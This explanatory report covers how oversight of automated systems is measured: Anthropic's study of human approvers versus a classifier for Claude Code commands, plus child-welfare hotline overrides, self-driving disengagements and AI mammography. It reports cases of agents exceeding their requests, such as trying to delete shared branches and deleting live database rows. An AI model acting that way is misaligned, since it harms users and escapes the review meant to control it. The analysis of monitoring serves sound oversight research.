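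On March 26, Anthropic introduced a feature that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and lasted 15 days.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, two models' results dropped by 3% on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

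It was also harder for Anthropic's staff to notice the problems because they were using different versions of the program from the public (InfoQ, 2026). An outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude had become more likely to start editing code before researching the problem. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but her work shows that customers can track changes in an agent's behavior from their own records.

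### Measures that would have shown the faults

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. The invoice company could do the same on a smaller scale by sending 200 invoices with known contents through its live workflow every day. If a configuration change cut off every document after the first page, the company would see the error in the set's two-page invoices on the first run. Simple checks on real outputs also help. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it releases new software.

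A cheaper kind of test looks for any change in the model, without judging the quality of its replies. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each service returned for the first token of its reply. These probabilities vary even when the model has not changed, so the researchers compared averages from different periods and calculated how often chance alone would produce as large a difference. They identified more than 35 likely changes.

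At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeating a set of 100 algebra questions. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter reported the probabilities these checks need. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text. Neither method shows whether the answers got better or worse. A test that takes a few samples an hour would also probably miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

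To estimate the damage from a silent fault, a company needs to know both how many outputs it affected and how long it lasted:

extra wrong outputs = outputs per day × share affected × increase in error rate × days until the fix

Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of the company's 2,000 daily invoices and raises the error rate on those invoices by 30 percentage points. It causes an average of 4.8 extra errors a day, so the total is about five if the company fixes the fault within a day and 144 if the fix takes 30 days. The service could have met a 99.9% availability objective in either case.

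## Developers approving an agent's commands and the measures for a reviewer

A company can plant an error in the work a reviewer checks and record whether the reviewer stops it, just as it can send test invoices through a model service to see whether the service still works. In 2026, Anthropic ran this kind of test on people supervising Claude Code, its programming agent.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode requires the developer's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A developer may get dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. In auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier, checks the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two kinds of check. Anthropic published it a week before making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans.

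### One dangerous command in each session

For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

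The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the table.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

### Adding one check to another

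If the two checks were independent, people would have stopped about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they stopped six (5%). Independent checks would produce a result this low well under 1% of the time. People and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, much as AI agents often fail on the same jobs.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, traces the usual explanation, that some cases are hard for everyone, to Eckhardt and Lee. They modeled why independently written versions of the same program tend to fail on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson observed this in 27 programs. In general,

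probability that both miss = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + covariance

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates. The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one checker tend to be hard for the other. In Anthropic's study, about 100 commands would have got past both checks if the misses were independent, and 110 did.

The classifier alone stopped 937 commands, and the classifier and testers together stopped 943. If the two checks had been fully independent, they would have stopped about 953. Dependence made a difference of only about ten commands because the testers caught so few.

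The rule for combining the checks matters far more. If either the person or the classifier can stop a command, together they stop 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the person can overrule the classifier, they stop only the 137 commands that both rejected, because people approved 85% of the commands that the classifier blocked. A real developer would probably look harder at a command they knew the classifier had blocked, but the study didn't test this.

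### Ability to tell and willingness to object

A low catch rate can mean that reviewers don't recognize dangerous commands, or that they recognize many of them but rarely object. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations, and Gaube and colleagues apply it to people who monitor AI.

Signal detection theory assumes that every command gives the reviewer an impression of danger. The impression varies from command to command, but it is stronger on average for dangerous commands than for safe ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ (pronounced "d prime") as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell safe commands from dangerous ones.

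The reviewer objects when the impression of danger passes a threshold, called the criterion. A lower threshold raises both the catch rate and the false-change rate, but leaves d′ the same. To calculate d′, a researcher needs both rates:

d′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-change rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who rejects 84% of dangerous commands and 16% of safe ones therefore has a d′ of about 2.

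Anthropic did not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so the table shows what their 13.6% catch rate would mean at three possible rejection rates for safe commands.

| Share of safe commands rejected | d′ |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 3% | 0.8 |
| 13.6% | 0 |

Testers who rejected only 0.1% of safe commands would be fairly good at recognizing danger but very reluctant to object. A company could improve their catch rate by encouraging them to object more often. Testers who rejected 13.6% of safe commands would be doing no better than chance. Encouraging them would only produce more false alarms, so they would need training or clearer information about what each command does.

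*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point about AI models that review recommendations. A single accuracy score can't show whether a reviewer's accuracy changed because it became better at seeing errors or because it became more suspicious.

Anthropic published both kinds of error for an earlier version of the classifier. In March 2026, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a fast first stage that leans toward blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flags.

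| | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 2.9 |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 3.6 |

The second stage lowers the classifier's catch rate but removes about 95% of the false blocks. The higher d′ suggests that it makes the classifier better at distinguishing dangerous actions from ordinary ones, as well as less likely to block. These d′ values are rough because they combine misses from only 52 real dangerous actions with false blocks from a separate set of 10,000 ordinary ones.

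### Approval rates in ordinary use

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many people approve the prompts without reading them, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches dangerous commands, because it is compatible with almost any catch rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. A reviewer who rejects all 100 and 200 safe ones approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 300 commands at random also approves 97%, but catches only about three of the dangerous ones.

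Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual commands. They don't approve everything out of habit. But they can reject a harmless plan because another approach would be better, so the gap doesn't measure how much less attention they pay to commands.

The approval rate also excludes actions that never produce a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems caused by agents. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3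 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. Since the sample contains only problems, it can't show how often review works.

A count of blocked commands has the same weakness as a count of approvals. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But false blocks alone could produce that figure. At the March false-block rate of 0.4% per action, and assuming false blocks are independent, about 10% of sessions would contain at least one if each session had about 26 safe actions. Gusto would have to check the blocked commands to know how many were dangerous.

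### Planting errors to measure what reviewers miss

A log of approved commands, like the invoice clerk's log, can't show the catch rate. Seeding faults makes the rate measurable, because whoever plants a fault knows where it is.

Suppose the invoice company plants 100 errors over 20 working days, and in that time the clerk catches 60 of them and corrects 1,200 real errors. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 2,000 real errors, and the clerk missed about 800. With only 100 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be from 50% to 69%, so the clerk could have missed between about 540 and 1,200.

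Instead of planting errors, a company could compare what two reviewers catch to estimate how many errors both miss. Anthropic's figures show that this estimate can be far too low. The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that people stopped, or 96%. Someone who didn't know the true total might assume that the classifier blocked 96% of all dangerous commands, and would then estimate a total of 978, with 35 missed by both the classifier and people. In fact, 110 got past both.

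Planted errors give a fair estimate only if they resemble real ones. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands for its study, but says its agents' real mistakes often look like reasonable problem-solving that goes too far. In one case, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. A tester who would have stopped an obviously dangerous command might have approved that one. Ghanem recommends comparing a reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors with the miss rate on independently planted errors. If the rate is higher on the machine's own errors, the reviewer and the machine probably share some blind spots.

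The test also needs safe cases, so that researchers can measure the false-change rate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, some unsafe and some legitimate. The researchers divided the volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Two versions contained the same facts, but one organized them by time and the other by their combined consequences, so a difference between those two groups would show the effect of the layout.

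### Long sessions and rare dangers

In Anthropic's study, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The catch rate may have fallen because testers were tired, or because they had learned from dozens of harmless prompts that the next one was probably harmless too. The late figure may also come from less careful testers, if people who approved prompts quickly got through more of them. Figures for false rejections would help explain the fall. If testers became less willing to object, their false rejections should have fallen too, but they need not have fallen if testers only became worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones.

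Researchers have studied a related problem in airport security, where almost no bags contain weapons. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments with simulated baggage X-rays, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the misses to volunteers needing more evidence before they reported a target, since their ability to recognize targets had not changed.

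A higher threshold can even be the best response to rare dangers. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold depends on how common the target is and on the costs of each mistake. A reviewer should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous command as from a safe one:

β = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a miss)

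Here *p* is the share of commands that are dangerous. The table shows the results for a hypothetical reviewer who has a d′ of 2, considers a miss 20 times as bad as a needless rejection, and always uses the best threshold.

| Dangerous commands | Catch rate | Safe commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 85% | 16% |
| 1 in 200 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 0.2% |

The reviewer's ability and priorities are the same in every row. For a reviewer to catch more than 17% of very rare dangers, a company has to accept more needless rejections or make dangerous commands easier to recognize.

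Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert. Airports use software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags, partly for this reason. But the catch rate measured while a company is planting many errors may be higher than the rate when it plants none.

People did much better in an experiment where unwanted actions were common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent's 18 actions over a simulated day, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Yan's figures imply that people who approved every action individually blocked about 60% of these seven, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54%. The tasks and participants were very different from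 Anthropic's, so the rarity of unwanted actions can't explain the whole difference.

Reducing the number of prompts did not help in Yan's experiment. A third group first set general rules, such as always or never allowing the agent to spend money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask", which required the agent to get their approval, and then approved many of the actions.

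### Weighing Anthropic's study

Anthropic designed the comparison and used it to justify a change to its own product. The sample was large enough that the testers' overall catch rate has a margin of error of only about 2 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is how well the result applies to developers at work.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Developers protecting their own files might catch more. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Both factors could have raised their catch rate above that of developers in ordinary work.

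Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show how much individuals differ. If one tester in seven would catch nearly every dangerous command and the rest almost none, a company could choose better reviewers. If every tester would catch about one in seven dangerous commands, the company would have to change the prompts or the procedure.

Anthropic also did not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 116 misses might come mostly from one or two commands that it allowed every time. The 89% would then be weaker evidence of how the classifier handles other commands, and the overlap between its misses and people's might depend on those few commands.

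Anthropic supports the result with data from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm.

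Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In its March article, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. The study can't test this advice because it measured the average tester, not a careful reviewer with a stake in the result.

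### How developers review agents at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers put effort into planning with an agent beforehand and reviewing the finished code, but they rarely watched it work.

Many of the developers interviewed took a good plan as evidence that the agent had done the work properly, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries for signs of trouble. These habits save time, but an agent can run a harmful command while carrying out a sound plan, and the damage may not appear in the finished code. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and most participants gave their agents small tasks, so the results may not apply to agents that work for hours.

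In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and asked separately about reviewing code and approving actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. A company therefore can't assume that a careful code reviewer is also careful with permission prompts.

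Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. All these answers are self-reports from volunteers, so they don't measure how many dangerous actions developers miss.

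Researchers disagree about how much improved design could help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation weakens the skills and attention that reviewers need. It recommends rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and adding pauses at important decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, focuses more on the prompts, which it says should state clearly what an action will affect and whether the user can undo it. It also warns software makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

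A team that tries any of these changes needs a record of what its agents did and what its reviewers approved. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

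## Child-welfare screeners, test drivers, and what override rates show

An organization that records its reviewers' decisions can measure the override rate, which is how often reviewers decide against the machine's output or take control from it. This rate can mislead a manager who takes a low one as a sign that the machine is good, or a high one as a sign that staff are alert. Two groups illustrate this: hotline staff who decide which families to investigate for child neglect, and test drivers in self-driving cars.

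### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. According to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), staff must investigate reports of abuse but have more discretion over reports that a child is at risk of harm. They can "screen in" these calls for investigation or "screen out" the family.

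Since August 2016, a computer model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped child-welfare screeners decide which calls to screen in for investigation. It uses county records on welfare, criminal justice and health to estimate how likely each child is to enter foster care or be the subject of another call. Staff see a single score from 1 to 20, based on the highest risk for any child on the call. If a child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

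The county later disclosed that a fault had produced some wrong scores. The software had sometimes read a zero where the county's files held other data, such as a family's history with child welfare. As with the silent service faults described earlier, the wrong scores looked plausible to staff.

The fault allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to study how staff responded to wrong scores, which would have been unethical to show them on purpose. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones on screen, using data on 11,802 referrals in which staff had a real choice. They counted a score as wrong if it differed from the recalculated one, whatever later happened to the child. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

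Staff screened in 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The rate for correct labels must therefore have been above 66%. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, for example, it would have been 69%. Staff followed wrong labels less often than correct ones, but still followed more than half of them. Some of those decisions may have been sensible, because a family with a correct score of 17 would still be near the top of the scale.

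The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Staff seem to have had good reason, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low and for only 15% of the others.

### Correcting the score or ignoring it

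De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for two opposite problems, automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking) and algorithm aversion (disregarding a machine after seeing it make mistakes). Staff who ignored the score altogether would also have appeared to correct its errors, because they could still hear the call and open the county's records.

The evidence suggests that staff did not completely disregard the tool. Among calls that met the criteria for the mandatory label, they screened in 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterward, while the rate for all calls stayed at about 45%. But once the tool was in use, staff screened in roughly the same share of calls that met the criteria however low the displayed score was, so the score seems to have had little influence on these cases.

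Another doubt is that some records had changed between the call and the recalculation, for instance because the county had identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. An investigation could cause such changes and so raise the recalculated score for families that staff had already chosen to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider these changes less important than the fault, but the changes could have made staff look somewhat better than they were at spotting scores that were too low.

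The researchers think it helped that staff could see the correct information in the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired later might not do as well.

### Overrides and racial disparities

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied whether staff's decisions changed racial disparities. Their *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* repeats an earlier analysis because the county had objected that the team's data and exclusions differed from its own. One problem was that a single child could appear under several identification numbers. With the county's data, the number of children fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

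The table shows the share of children screened in among calls that left staff a choice.

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that staff reduced the tool's racial disparity by 10.8 percentage points, close to the 11 points found in the original data. But the actual gap hardly changed after the county introduced the tool. If the tool alone would have widened the gap, staff prevented that, but they did little to narrow the existing gap.

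The size of the reduction also depends on a policy the county never used. The last row shows what would happen if the county investigated every child the tool rated high-risk, or 58% of all the children. If it investigated only the mandatory group, the rates would be 32.5% and 20.8%, a gap of 11.7 points.

A smaller gap doesn't show that the individual overrides were correct. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it, at 51.0% to 46.5%. With the county's data, staff using the tool were more accurate, at 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because staff were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

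Both studies concern the tool's first version. A second version replaced it in December 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The department's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use and as supporting, not replacing, professional judgment.

Families aren't allowed to know their scores, according to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center, so they have little chance to catch a wrong one. In April 2026, a federal judge let a disabled couple proceed with a lawsuit alleging that the agency took their child because of their disabilities. NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals of children, connects the tool to the case, although the couple are suing only county staff.

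### Correct and incorrect overrides

An override rate, like an approval rate for an agent's commands, combines good decisions with bad ones. Separating them requires four counts, similar to those in the invoice clerk's table. An acceptance is correct if the machine's answer was right, and an override is correct if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 for experiments in which people make a judgment, see the machine's advice and then decide again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

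relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the right answer / cases in which the person is wrong at first and the machine is right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps the right answer / cases in which the person is right at first and the machine is wrong

Suppose two teams each make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. Each team's first judgment is right in 700 cases, and the machine is right in 800. The team and the machine are both right in 560 cases and both wrong in 60. That leaves 240 cases in which only the machine is right and 140 in which only the team is right. Neither team changes its mind when the machine agrees with it.

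| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 728 | 776 |
| Incorrect acceptances | 144 | 96 |
| Correct overrides | 56 | 104 |
| Incorrect overrides | 72 | 24 |
| Override rate | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Relative AI reliance | 168/240 = 70% | 216/240 = 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 56/140 = 40% | 104/140 = 74% |
| Final decisions that are right | 78.4% | 88.0% |

The teams have the same override rate, but Team B does much better. Team A improves on its own first judgments, which were right 70% of the time, but it would have done slightly better by always following the machine. For yes-or-no decisions, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct, and 44% of Team A's are. This rule treats all errors as equally bad, but a hotline may reasonably accept several needless investigations to avoid missing one child in danger.

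Relative self-reliance is also different from the catch rate. Team A corrects 56 of the machine's 200 errors, a catch rate of 28%. Its relative self-reliance is higher, at 40%, because that ratio leaves out the 60 errors the team would have made anyway. A company that wants to know how many machine errors get through needs the catch rate. The two reliance ratios are more useful for judging whether people handle disagreement with the machine well.

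A change that improves one ratio can worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were more likely to adopt correct advice when explanations used examples than when they used features of the case. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

An overall score can also hide this kind of problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad.

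Neither ratio can be calculated for the Allegheny hotline, because the studies have no record of what staff would have decided before they saw the score, and for many calls nobody knows the right decision.

### Families nobody investigated

A social worker visits only the families that staff screen in, and the visit gives the county some evidence of whether the decision was justified. Because there is no visit after a decision to screen out, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted such a decision as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months.

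Suppose staff override the mandatory label on calls about 340 families, and 34 of those families are reported again within two months. By the evaluation's measure, the other 306 overrides, or 90%, were correct. But the measure can't show whether some of the 306 families had a child in danger whom nobody reported again, or whether some of the 34 repeat calls were groundless.

One outcome the tool predicts is foster care placement. The county places a child in foster care after an investigation, so a decision not to investigate makes placement less likely. If staff wrongly screen out a family with a high score and the child stays at home, the record will suggest that the tool overestimated the risk. Treatment can similarly make a correct sepsis alert look false, but the treated patient has benefited, while the child may have gone without help.

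The county could learn more by investigating a random sample of the families it would otherwise screen out, but this would put some families through an intrusive investigation mainly for measurement. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, avoided this by choosing at random which families' scores workers could see. It reports less harm to children and smaller racial disparities when workers had the tool. This method can test whether the tool helps overall without determining whether each override was correct.

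### Takeovers per mile

Self-driving cars with test drivers also produce a record of overrides. California used to require manufacturers to report disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode, during tests on public roads. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 of these events from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The mileage in the table is an estimate from the published counts and rates.

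| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much farther. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo but about seven times the rate. Even the rates don't rank the four systems fairly if the companies tested on different roads or gave their drivers different instructions about when to take over.

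To estimate each company's trend, Pan and colleagues fitted this model to its monthly totals:

expected disengagements = miles driven × exp(*a* + *b* × month)

A negative *b* means the rate is falling. For Waymo, *b* was −0.021, a fall of 2.1% a month, or about 40% over two years. This result depends on how evenly the events were spread, so it may not show clear progress.

### Clustered events and Waymo's trend

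The Poisson model, the usual starting point for counts like these, assumes that events happen independently. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month. With a constant rate and mileage, the model would predict a standard deviation of about three, the square root of nine.

Real disengagements can come in clusters. A stretch of bad weather, a software update or a new set of streets might produce many in one month. Pan and colleagues measured the extra variation with a dispersion factor:

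φ = Σ ((actual − expected)² / expected) / degrees of freedom

The sum covers all the months, and the degrees of freedom are the number of months minus the number of quantities estimated from them. If the Poisson model is right, φ should be about 1. It was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI.

Clustered events provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. For example, ten disengagements caused by one faulty update reveal only one problem. With a φ of 2.03, Waymo's 224 events provide about as much information on its trend as 110 independent events would.

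The correction multiplies the margin of error by the square root of φ, or about 1.4 for Waymo. Before the correction, the 95% range for Waymo's monthly change ran from a fall of about 4.2% to a rise of 0.1%. Afterward, it ran from a fall of about 5.1% to a rise of 1.0%. Pan and colleagues had called the trend "weakly negative", but they now consider it indistinguishable from zero and recommend further monitoring instead of a claim of progress. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI are large enough to remain significant.

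The data are compatible with both no change and a substantial fall, so this result does not show that Waymo failed to improve. The correction does not explain the clusters, and changes in a company's fleet or routes could affect the trend. Pan and colleagues also point out that monthly totals hide differences between individual vehicles.

A company that tracks its staff's overrides could make the same mistake. One change to a large supplier's invoice layout might lead a clerk to make 50 corrections in a week. A manager who treated them as 50 independent events would be too confident that the software was getting worse.

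### When a takeover is not a failure

A driver may take over because the car is about to hit something, because a situation looks uncomfortable or because the test is finished. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules that the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions. A disengagement count can also understate danger. Pan and colleagues note that it misses hazardous behavior when the driver does not intervene.

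The rate therefore depends on the driver as well as the car:

takeovers per mile = *h* × *c* + *u*

Here *h* is the number of times per mile the car needs help, *c* is the share of those times the driver intervenes, and *u* is the number of unnecessary takeovers per mile. Suppose a car needs help five times in 100,000 miles. A cautious driver intervenes 90% of those times and also takes over eight times unnecessarily, making 12.5 takeovers on average. After months of smooth driving, the driver relaxes, intervenes only 60% of the times the car needs help, and takes over unnecessarily four times. Takeovers fall by 44%, to seven, but the car has not improved, and the average number of times it needs help and the driver fails to intervene has risen from 0.5 to 2.

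The falling rates at Cruise and Pony AI could therefore reflect better cars, changes in their drivers' behavior or both. As with the hotline, the record usually lacks the outcome needed to tell these explanations apart, because nobody sees what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. Engineers could try to reconstruct this in a simulator, but the answer would depend on how realistically the simulator predicted other road users' behavior.

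Pressure to report fewer takeovers could also make testing more dangerous, since a company can lower the count by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening. Collisions measure harm more directly, but they are rarer and need their own analysis. Pan and colleagues warn against adding collisions and disengagements together as if they were equally severe.

### California's current reporting rules

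California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, that dropped disengagement reporting. The DMV said the reporting had not provided meaningful safety insights. Manufacturers had opposed expanding it and argued for measures more closely connected to safety.

Manufacturers now have to report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a relevant system failure. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines this as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably performing its part of the driving. Takeovers made only out of caution no longer count. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that the reporting requirements also cover hard braking, collisions, miles traveled and immobilized vehicles. The requirement for immobilized vehicles applies to cars operating without a driver,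 which have no test driver takeovers to count. Some of the rules took effect immediately, and others start later.

The new measure excludes many harmless takeovers, but someone has to decide why each takeover happened. If all the equipment works and the software misjudges what a cyclist is about to do, a manufacturer might not consider this a malfunction, though it might still count because the definition includes degraded performance. Two companies could classify similar events differently and report different figures even if their cars performed equally well. The new counts also can't extend the 2017–2019 series, because a drop could come entirely from the narrower definition.

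Regulators also receive information from outside the companies. Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV banned Waymo's self-driving cars from state freeways in November after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard". A failure rate averaged over all roads could miss a danger that occurs mainly on freeways, so failures and miles would both have to be counted separately for each type of road.

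## Breast-cancer screening with AI and measuring the whole team by outcomes

Radiologists who read breast scans are more likely to find out about their mistakes than child-welfare staff, who often never learn whether a child they decided not to investigate was in danger. A cancer that a radiologist misses may cause symptoms within a year or two. Researchers can therefore test the software and the radiologists together. They assign women at random to screening with or without AI, then count the cancers that each workflow finds and misses.

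Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each one and recall the woman for more tests if they see something suspicious. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading, but many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### One reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could choose which mammograms need a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the design. A computer randomly assigned mammograms from four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a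 die before a session to decide which group to work on.

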